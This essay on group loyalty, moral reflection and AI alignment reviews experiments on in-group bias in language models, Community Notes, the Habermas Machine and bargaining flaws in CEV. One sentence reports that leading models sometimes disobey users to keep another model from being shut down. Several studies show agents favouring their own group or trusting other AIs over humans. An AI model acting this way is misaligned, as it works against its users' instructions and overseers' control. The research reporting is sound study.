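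Faria and colleagues also argue that impartial groups can't last. They imagine one set of genes that makes people help outsiders only when their own group benefits, and another that makes people generous even when outsiders give nothing back. People with the first set take what people with the second offer, have more children and eventually replace them. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom they criticise, reply that moral thinking is flexible, and that people who have enough to live on can afford to care about everyone. Faria and colleagues answer that what matters is having more children than one's rivals, and that disasters will bring scarcity back.

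Even if this prediction is correct, it is about which values would spread, not which ones people would approve of after reflection. A trait can outlast its rivals even if everyone who has it wishes they didn't. The prediction also depends on generous groups being unable to protect themselves, for instance by no longer helping groups that never help them back. It is mainly useful here as a warning that people who became impartial might not stay in the majority.

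Loyalty without hostility can still badly harm outsiders, as it did when the town's employers hired from their own bank first. A defender of loyalty could accept rules against this, and Faria and colleagues distinguish the kind of tribalism they admire from kinds that cause needless suffering. Reflection might therefore leave people who love their own group but accept limits on what they may do for it.

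### What happens when people think harder

Researchers have tested whether ability and discussion make ordinary people less partisan, though nobody can observe people who know everything and have reflected for centuries. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues gave Americans a problem about whether a policy worked. For example, crime might have fallen in 150 of 200 cities with a gun ban and in 45 of 50 cities without one. The ban looks effective if you compare 150 with 45, but crime fell in 75% of the cities with the ban and 90% of those without it. When the same kind of problem was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually did better. When it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most polarised.

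This result became famous as evidence that clever people use their ability to defend their own side. Later replications cast doubt on it, including one by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021). Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that intelligence makes partisanship worse. The replications do not show that intelligence reduces it either, since numerate people could be as partisan as anyone else. All of these experiments tested how people judge evidence, which may have little to do with how much they care about outsiders.

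An experiment called America in One Room came closer to what CEV's defenders have in mind. In 2019 its organisers brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing material, discussed policy in small moderated groups and asked experts questions. Afterwards, Democrats and Republicans felt more warmly towards each other.

This supports Yudkowsky's idea that people should "grow up farther together" in the extrapolation, and it fits what happened at the Middle Grove camp. But the weekend combined information, discussion and friendly contact, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The organisers also made sure both sides got a fair hearing. People who spent the same weekend talking only to their own party might have come home more hostile. The result is encouraging about reflection under good conditions, which someone still has to choose.

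### Human agreement and machine impartiality

Even if reflection makes people impartial, it might not do the same for a machine. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that human sympathy began as a shortcut. Early humans needed to predict each other, and because their brains worked almost identically, the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. Imagining someone's feelings also meant sharing them, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside, and it could predict their pain very well without minding it. If sympathy is what makes people more impartial when they reflect, a machine that reflected for just as long might never become impartial.

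A machine could also be impartial even if people never agree. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a language model has no class, race, nationality or family, so it has no group to favour. He wonders whether it could judge fairly between people because its training text describes so many lives. But he lists less flattering explanations for answers that sound fair. The model may be averaging the opinions in its data, repeating the views of the educated institutions that wrote much of it, or using the inclusive language that its developers rewarded. He adds that a system with lasting goals and a role in an organisation could acquire interests that bias its advice.

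Even real impartiality would not be enough, because a machine could treat Northbankers and Southbankers exactly alike while caring about neither, for example by flooding both banks to build a dam. A machine with no loyalties could also serve an owner who favors one group. To test whether a model is fair or only sounds fair, Neuman proposes swapping the groups in otherwise identical cases and comparing the model's answers from before and after its developers trained it to be agreeable.

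## What present AI models have taken over

Developers train language models on text and judgments from people who belong to groups, even if the models themselves do not. Researchers have therefore repeated the classic experiments on group loyalty with AI models as the participants. The results offer some evidence on whether AI systems inherit human group conflict, at least for models of the past few years.

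### Sentences about "us" and "them"

An early study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023), looked only at how models finish sentences. Each of 56 models wrote two thousand sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate program rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56% of the "We are" sentences would be.

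The same tilt appeared in web text that developers use to train such models, where the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%. Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from this human average, as one would expect of models trained to predict such text.

Further training could reduce or increase the bias. Compared with similar models, those trained to follow instructions showed less hostility to "them" but about as much warmth towards "us". Training older models on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans raised the two figures from 86% to 361% and from 82% to 550%. When the researchers first removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the tweets, training on the rest left one model's bias at or below its original level.

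The "we" in these sentences refers to the imagined writer, which may often be a company describing itself. The study therefore shows that models reproduce a human way of writing, but not that they take a side themselves.

In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked it to rate political statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). With no assigned party, it averaged −1.53 on Republican statements and 2.43 on Democratic ones. As a Republican, it averaged 0.90 on Republican statements and −0.54 on Democratic ones, so it moved 2.43 points towards Republican views and 2.97 points away from Democratic ones.

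Dong and colleagues call the second shift out-group bias, but it isn't necessarily hostility, since a Republican can disagree with Democrats about taxes and still wish them well. The instruction also described the party's view of government, and the shifts were much smaller without that description. GPT-4o was playing roles assigned to it, one for each party.

### A game with made-up groups

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) used a better test, which put models in groups with no political associations and measured how they treated the members. It covered 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each game had eight agents, all running on the same model, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent kept a log of what it had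 given and received, and of everyone's group. Chen then gave the agents single decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether they could see the group labels or the log.

The most important difference between versions was whether an agent could keep points for itself. When it couldn't, it divided ten points between two others, like the boys in Tajfel's experiments. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other group. The table shows how much favouritism came from a label alone and how much a history of play added.

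| Model | Label, giving free | Added by history, giving free | Label, giving costly | Added by history, giving costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

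A meaningless label was enough to make GPT-5.6 Terra send nearly everything to its own group when giving was free, but the label's effect fell to about two points when the model could keep points for itself. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect in the free version, the same change reduced the median effect from about six points to about two. Chen notes that all earlier published experiments of this kind on language models used the free version, so they probably exaggerated the effect of a label.

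Chen argues that a free division invites a model to act out its group membership, since only the label in the question distinguishes the two recipients. The effects of small wording changes support this. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero.

But favouritism falls partly because agents that keep more points have fewer to give. An agent that keeps seven points has only three left, so its favouritism can't exceed three. In the wording test, agents kept about four points and the label's effect was about 2.6, which is still over 40% of what they gave away. The label does matter less when agents can keep the points themselves, but the raw figures exaggerate the change.

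The same arithmetic affects the figures for a history of play. In the free version, the label had often already pushed favouritism close to its maximum, so history could add little. In the costly version, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while most models with one kept fewer than three. History therefore made agents more generous overall as well as more selective about who benefited.

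The selectiveness was still real, since the effect of history grew with the number of rounds and extended to newcomers who carried a group's label but had not yet dealt with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism between two such newcomers rose by about 3.5 points after a history of play.

### Copying what the group does

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and Claude Opus 5.5 seemed free of this. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during and after live play. But it had opened every game with an even split, so its agents had seen only fair behaviour. To see how they would act among less fair players, Chen replaced the real log with a scripted one. The next table gives the favouritism that followed each script when giving left the giver with less and the labels were hidden, though agents could still recognise the other players by name.

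| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Agent's group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most of the models seem to have taken over a readiness to treat people as those around them do, which is more general than loyalty to their own group. All 18 favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, which models with a fixed loyalty would not have done. None split the points evenly after every script, as they would have if they had outgrown group loyalty.

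Astra's fairness in live play is therefore weak evidence of how it would act among people who already favour their own group. Suppose an employer in a divided town asks it to help choose staff and shows it years of records in which people from each side of the river hired others from their own side. If the pattern in the points game carried over, Astra would continue the practice without anyone telling it to. Nobody has tested this, and a model might recognise discrimination more readily in hiring than in a points game.

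Opus 5.5 came closest to avoiding in-group favouritism. It barely favoured its own side even when everyone else did, but it copied generosity towards the other side. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour one's own. The result shows that a model can have such a reluctance, but not where it comes from. Greater ability alone probably doesn't explain it, because Sonnet 5.5 and Astra are also capable and both gave their own side more than five extra points after the first script. In live play, the history effect was about twice as large for GPT-5.6 Terra as for the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. This is what one would expect if intelligence and goals can vary independently.

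More capable models did seem better at judging individuals. In another script, each group favoured itself, but one group-mate had always been stingy to the agent and one outsider had always been generous to it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by as much as 8.9 points, while the four smallest still gave more to the stingy group-mate. When Chen displayed the group labels, two of the mid-range models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, went back to favouring their group-mate.

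Chen calls the general pattern conformity to a norm, but reciprocity could explain much of it. When each group favours itself, an agent's group-mates have also been generous to it. In live play, each agent's log covered only its own exchanges, so what it learned about a group was largely how that group had treated it. Reciprocity toward individuals doesn't explain favouring newcomers, who have given nobody anything. That resembles stereotyping, in which an agent expects certain behaviour from a stranger, or rewards the stranger for it, because others with the same label behaved that way. Under either reading, the models have no fixed loyalty, and an agent would become fairer by seeing its own group act fairly if it conforms, or by being treated fairly by the other group if it reciprocates.

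### Betrayal, persecution and changing sides

Chen also wrote continuations in which one group turned against an agent. When the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, favouritism did not change in a consistent direction, rising by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and falling by 2.0 for GPT-5.1. By contrast, the boys at Robbers Cave became hostile within days of a much milder contest.

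Mistreatment by the agent's own group had a clearer effect. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents stopped giving to group-mates who had taken no part in it, and mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other side. The most effective remedy was for the rest of the group to reprimand the culprits publicly. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the culprits returned what they had taken, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 when nobody did anything. Chen's account explains this better than repayment does, because the reprimand gave the agent only information about what its group would tolerate.

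Agents' statements about loyalty poorly predicted their actions. With a neutral third group available, no agents on some models said they would leave after persecution by the other group. But when Chen let them leave by giving up three points, between 30% and 100% of agents on several of those models did. A developer who relied on such statements to learn a model's loyalties would make the same mistake as one who relies on what people profess in public.

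When the groups started out with unequal wealth, GPT-4.1's agents favoured their own group by 5.5 points if they were poor and 1.2 if they were rich. But poor agents hardly ever took a free chance to join a richer group, usually explaining that their group-mates had been good to them. Nearly all of GPT-4o's agents accepted an invitation from the richest group, but hardly any did on the models whose agents were most loyal after a shared history.

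None of these games measures hostility as the Halevy game did. An agent can keep or withhold points, but it can't give up its own points to destroy another agent's. An agent that gives its persecutor nothing may want the persecutor to suffer, or may just prefer to give to someone else. The points also buy nothing, so keeping them is a cost only within the prompt's scenario.

The effect sizes are also uncertain. Rewording the prompt typically moved the history effect by about two points, and a plain-prose version removed it in GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. The tests on Claude were fewer and left out Anthropic's most capable model. A capable model may also recognise a famous experiment and give the answer it thinks proper. Chen argues that recitation can't explain why models favoured the other group after the third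 script, since the textbook result is favouritism towards one's own. That is a good reply for most of the models, but it doesn't rule out that Astra split evenly partly because it recognised the experiment.

### Believing one's own side

Favouritism can also affect what a model accepts as true. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, questions with one correct answer. Before answering, the models saw seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. They adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, 16.7% when the participants belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. In a comparable 1990 experiment with people, the rate rose from 32% to 58% with their own group and fell to 8% with the other, so group membership affected the models much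 less.

Doubting the other group helped here because that group was always wrong. But the models had not checked the answer, and a habit of discounting outsiders would do harm whenever outsiders are right. A sign of this appeared when the researchers added one participant who gave the correct answer. In a classic human experiment, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a dissenter from the majority's own group made little difference. When the majority was the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to adopt the wrong one, which it did 21.4% of the time.

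In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with characters instead of labels. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B a short description of a character to play. Each model first answered a question correctly, then received answers from two other characters, one similar to its own and one very different. When both were wrong, the models adopted the similar character's answer more often. When only the different character was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the correct answer. Similar characters who were wrong remained more persuasive even when dissimilar ones outnumbered them three to one. Hiding the descriptions removed most of the bias, so it came mainly from who was speaking rather than how well they argued.

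The bias was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o did worse on its own (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Lei and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on identity when a question is hard. A more mundane explanation is that a model confident in its answer barely changes it for either character, so their influence can differ only slightly. Under either explanation, the bias would matter most on questions where people most need help.

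In both studies, a simple change removed much of the bias. When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, the figures were 6.7% without labels, 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and the differences were no longer statistically significant on average. A small effect remained for arbitrary labels such as Blue and Green. Lei and colleagues reduced the bias most by telling the model to ignore identity and judge only the arguments. People rarely give up their loyalties so easily, which suggests that much of the models' bias is a shortcut in quick answers rather than a stable value.

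Reasoning would not necessarily change the favouritism in Chen's games. They included two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and both strongly favoured their own group after a history of play. Careful thought can answer a question of fact, but nothing in a points game shows that an even split is correct, so an agent can reason well and still conclude that its group-mates deserve more.

### Labels that divide a team

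The experiments so far mostly measured one model's choices at a time. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how group labels affect a team with a common goal. Each team had 9 to 25 agents drawn from up to five families of open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game the agents had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority, and in the other they had to vote members out until only a few remained. Everyone succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by backing its own family.

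The agents split into factions whenever labels showed which family each of them came from. On a scale where about 0 meant that voting blocs had no relation to family and 1 meant a perfect match, scores rose from between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels to between 0.24 and 0.53 with labels in the election, and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the exclusion game. Labelled teams used about 30% more rounds, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

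When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a Gemma agent might believe it was a Qwen, the factions mostly formed around the false labels rather than the actual models. Factions also formed around colour labels such as teal and coral, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole explanation. The agents also did worse on difficult science questions when they could see the labels, although that task also required them to elect a leader to submit the team's answer.

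Differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict Chen, who found that a label alone does little once a decision means giving something up. These agents lost nothing individually by backing their own kind, as in the version of the points game where agents gave nothing up. The vote also ran for up to 20 or 30 rounds, so a slight early bias could become a pattern that the agents then followed, as Chen's results on history would predict. Del Giudice and colleagues tested none of the closed models that Chen used, so nobody knows whether Astra or Opus 5.5 would form factions in these games.

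The blocs may come from a need to coordinate rather than from loyalty. Nine agents with no reason to prefer any candidate need some way to narrow the field, and "start with the Gemmas" is an obvious one. People who have to meet in a strange city without a phone pick a landmark for the same reason. But members of each family might settle on a different starting point and then get stuck. The harm to the team is the same in either case, and so is the researchers' proposed remedy of hiding the labels from the agents. That remedy wouldn't work in a town, where people know which bank of the river they live on.

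### Humans as the other group

AI systems might also come to treat each other as the in-group and people as the out-group, which would be worse. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents in two groups. As in Tajfel's experiment, each agent chose a column from a table of payoffs, where more for one recipient meant less for the other. When all the recipients were agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three kinds of table. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, they treated the two groups about equally.

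Wang and colleagues think the models have absorbed a bias from human text and, separately, a rule about treating people well that restrains the bias. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The agents gave up nothing by giving to others, so Chen's objection to divisions of that kind applies here too, and fairness to people might also weaken if the agents had to give something up for it.

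Soffer and colleagues found a partly similar exception. Their models adopted a wrong answer from a human majority 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly less than the 13.3% when participants had no labels. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train models to defer to people, or because models already assume that unlabelled participants are human. The models adopted the same wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from other AI systems. So in this test they did not treat people as an enemy group, but they were still more easily persuaded by other AIs. The two studies can both be right, because a model can follow a rule against short-changing people without believing what they say.

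Loyalty to other systems may also show up outside such games. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes disobey their users to keep another model from being shut down.

### Lives weighed by nationality

A model can also favour groups to which it does not belong. The best-known claim of this kind comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly showed models two outcomes, such as a number of people from one country being saved or a number from another, and asked which the model preferred. It had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

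Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does for reward models. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

The researchers used these utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives. According to Arctotherium's summary in *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Pakistanis and Indians came next, while Italians, French, Germans and Britons ranked just above Americans, who came last. Ordinary in-group favouritism does not explain this ranking, because a model that had simply inherited the loyalties of its mostly English-language training text or its American developer should have placed Americans near the top.

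The figure of 20 sounds more definite than the model choices it is based on. The method assumes that utility rises by a fixed amount each time the number of lives doubles, and 20 is a little over four doublings. If a doubling adds only 0.1 to an outcome's utility and every outcome has a variance of 1, a utility gap of 0.43 between two nationalities gives an exchange rate of 20, but the model would pick the favoured nationality only 62% of the time when the number of lives is equal. If a doubling added 0.5, the same exchange rate would need a gap of about 2.2, and the model would pick the favoured nationality 94% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a model can produce a large exchange rate partly because its choices depend only weakly on how many people are saved.

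Critics have also questioned whether models still rank lives when they can call them equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that the lives were equally valuable, and GPT-4o rated them as equal. Removing the midpoint brought back a ranking of countries. According to a comment in the discussion of *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, Mazeika himself wrote that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that reasoning removed most of the models' bias towards their own group.

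*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries also shift with the context in which it is used, which casts doubt on whether it has one fixed set of weights for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such preferences affect what a model does. It compared work that models produced for outcomes they had ranked high, including lives saved in particular countries, with work for outcomes they had ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which found no overall difference in quality. The gaps in utility between the outcomes were mostly large, averaging 2.18, so close rankings do not explain the result.

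Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcome a model would pick if forced to choose, while their critics mostly asked whether it keeps that preference when it can decline, think or act. Both questions can matter in practice. A chatbot asked about the worth of Nigerians and Americans can say they are equal, but a system that must send a single dose of medicine to one of two patients has no neutral option. If it answers quickly and always leans the same way, a slight preference will decide every close case.

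## Agreement, bargains and shared rules between groups that still disagree

If reflection never brings the Northbankers and Southbankers to the same values, an AI system that serves the whole town still has to act on the clinic, the reservoir and the holy day. It might look for plans that both groups already accept. Where there are none, it might help them bargain, or apply rules that each group can live with for its own reasons. Developers have built and tested systems that look for agreement. The theory of bargaining is well developed, but it gives alarming results when one party wants to hurt another. Work on shared rules still consists mostly of proposals.

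### Notes that both sides find helpful

Birdwatch, the Twitter programme whose users marked down their political opponents' notes, now runs on X under the name Community Notes. Its scoring method allows for partisan rating. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which they developed at Twitter. It predicts whether user u will rate note n as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0):

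rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is how readily people in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this user is than most. The user's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n, can each be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoints and generosity can't explain. Twitter showed a note to the public only if i_n was at least 0.40. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without anyone labelling users as left or right.

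The algorithm looks for the values that best predict the ratings, with a small penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to its slant whenever slant can explain it. Suppose every Northbanker has a viewpoint of +1 and every Southbanker −1, all raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. Four notes would then score as follows.

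| Raters who found the note helpful | Share of all raters | Slant (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 Northbankers, 10 of 10 Southbankers | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 Northbankers, 5 of 10 Southbankers | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 of 100 Northbankers, 0 of 10 Southbankers | 91% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 Northbankers, no Southbankers rated it | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Only the first note would appear. The third was approved by 91% of its raters, and an earlier version of Birdwatch, which required 84%, would have shown it. But for the model to predict a 1 from every Northbanker and a 0 from every Southbanker, i_n + f_n must equal 0.5 and i_n − f_n must equal −0.5. Both hold only if the note's slant (f_n) is 0.5 and its helpfulness (i_n) is 0. The fourth note has no such opposing ratings, so any two numbers that add up to 0.5 would fit, and the unequal penalties put most of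 the 0.5 into slant.

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. In a second survey, in April 2022, the figure for the new algorithm's notes was 26%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a tweet were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet it. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

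The method can overlook people outside the main groups. It gives each user a single number for viewpoint, because a second number barely improved its predictions. If a few fishing families live on both banks and object to a note that everyone else likes, their objection may not show up as a separate viewpoint, and the note will appear. The algorithm runs twice, and before the second run it drops raters who too often disagreed with the first result, along with people who wrote poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. They keep out people who rate carelessly or in bad faith, but they can also remove sincere dissenters.

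An AI developer could use the same idea to train a reward model, scoring answers by i_n instead of by their average rating. Halpern and colleagues point out that ordinary reward training already favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. The usual complaint is that this makes the winning answers bland. But ordinary training gives each rater equal weight, so 100 Northbankers can still outvote 10 Southbankers. Researchers call the Community Notes approach bridging, and it prevents this by giving each side something close to a veto. This also means that if all the Southbankers support the clinic and all the Northbankers oppose it, a plan that includes the clinic will have an i_n of about zero, even if the Northbankers oppose it only out of hostility.

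### Statements that a divided group will endorse

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new text for a group to agree on, whereas Community Notes can only choose among notes that people have already written. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

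Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted many statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then counted the predicted rankings as votes, using a rule under which near-copies of a statement can't distort the result. The Borda count lacks this protection, and in the earlier example adding a paraphrase of plan x made x win. The members ranked the leading statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a new set of statements that took the criticisms into account.

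To compare the system with people, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 groups at random and trained them as mediators, with a generous bonus available for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were somewhat longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

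The criticisms helped. In three sets of experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so another experiment included some revised statements from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. The groups ranked these lower than the statements that used the criticisms.

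People's own opinions also moved closer together after they used the Habermas Machine, but not when they only read each other's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Support for the majority's position grew, which could mean that the minority found the majority's arguments convincing or that it gave way to the larger side. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first drafts of the machine's statements gave each side weight in proportion to its size, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share.

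These groups disagreed about policy, which is a much milder conflict than the ones that make alignment hard. The researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, nobody stood to lose anything, and they acknowledged that the method needs people to take part in good faith. Groups can also endorse the same statement without agreeing on a decision. Residents of both banks might happily sign a paragraph saying that everyone in town deserves good health care and that new services should respect local feeling, and still disagree about whether to build the clinic.

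The team's 2026 paper discusses how to make the system fairer and larger but reports no new experiment. Critics have mostly questioned the system's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion, so a machine that maximises endorsement may work against the deliberation he had in mind. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think such tools take the politics out of political questions. This objection is strongest when one side has a real grievance. A Southbanker who has to sit at the back of the ferry may need the town to hear her complaint more than she needs a statement that Northbankers can also endorse.

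### Bargains and fallbacks

Two groups that can't agree on what is best may each accept less than they want in return for something else. What they will accept depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each gets if bargaining fails. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. If a deal is worth u_A and u_B to the two parties and their fallbacks are worth d_A and d_B, they should choose the deal that maximises

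(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B).

Suppose the banks are dividing 100 units of water and each would get nothing without a deal. The product of their gains is highest when each takes 50. Suppose instead that Northbank controls the dam and would get 40 units without a deal, while the rest would run to waste. If Northbank takes x units, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is highest at x = 70. Each bank then gets 30 units more than it would without a deal, but Southbank ends up with less than half as much as Northbank.

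Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks a deal when another available deal would be better for both parties. It gives parties in identical positions the same result. The outcome stays the same if an option that nobody chose is removed, or if one party's numbers are rescaled. The last condition is valuable for AI systems because it means nobody needs to compare how strongly the two groups feel, which was a problem for the methods that add up or equalise people's values. If the Northbankers multiply all their scores by ten, or add ten points to each, the same deal wins.

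However, the rule is only as fair as the fallbacks. In the reservoir case, breaking the dam would leave both banks with nothing, but Southbank could still gain by threatening to do it. If Northbank believes the threat, its fallback drops from 40 to 0, the division returns to 50–50, and Southbank gains 20 units.

### When a wish to harm buys influence

The designers of an AI that bargains on humanity's behalf would have to choose a fallback in case the sides can't agree. A published version of coherent extrapolated volition uses a parliament, an idea Bostrom first proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each side sends delegates in proportion to its support, and they negotiate as though a lottery would pick the winner, with each side's chance equal to its share of the votes. The fallback is in effect rule by a randomly drawn dictator, which seems fair because everyone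 has the same chance of being drawn.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg argued that this fallback rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Suppose 90% of people form a majority and 10% a minority, and the majority values its own rule at 1. If minority rule would be worth 0 to the majority, the majority's fallback is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If the minority would use its power to harm them, so that its rule is worth −10, the fallback is

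0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

The majority would now rather receive nothing than face the lottery. Nash's rule shows how much this is worth to the minority. Suppose the two sides divide the world's resources, and a share s is worth s to the majority while the rest is worth 1 − s to the minority. The minority values its own rule at about 1 and the majority's at 0, so the lottery, its fallback, is worth 0.1 to it. Suppose also that the minority cares so little about doing harm that it would give up the chance to do so for almost any gain in resources.

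| Value of minority rule to the majority | Majority's fallback | Majority's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 85% |
| −10 | −0.1 | 40% |
| −18 | −0.9 | 0% |

With a value of −10, the minority's share rises from 10% to 60% without anyone being harmed. If the minority cared more about the harm than about the resources, the bargain would include some harm as well. These figures apply when each side bargains as a single party. If 100 people bargained separately and the rule multiplied all their gains together, the minority would get 20% in the same case, which is still twice its share of the population.

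A ban on threats would not fix this. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a condition that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but does not fully define it. A blackmailer threatens to do something she would rather not do. Cederborg's minority sincerely wants to do harm, so its delegates would not be blackmailing anyone in this sense. They only have to describe what they would do if they won the lottery.

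Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The fallback, a lottery to pick a dictator, is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. He concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation, and that anyone who can't reliably notice such problems, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to build CEV.

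Other readers of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* were less worried. One expected that hardly anyone would still want to torture others after proper reflection, and that those who did would have too few votes to matter. The 1% example weakens the point about votes, because a small group can make up for its size with the severity of the harm it wants. The same reader suggested that future minds might be built to feel happiness as intensely as suffering. That would help a good deal, because the majority keeps 85% of the resources in the table when minority rule is as bad for it as majority rule is good for it.

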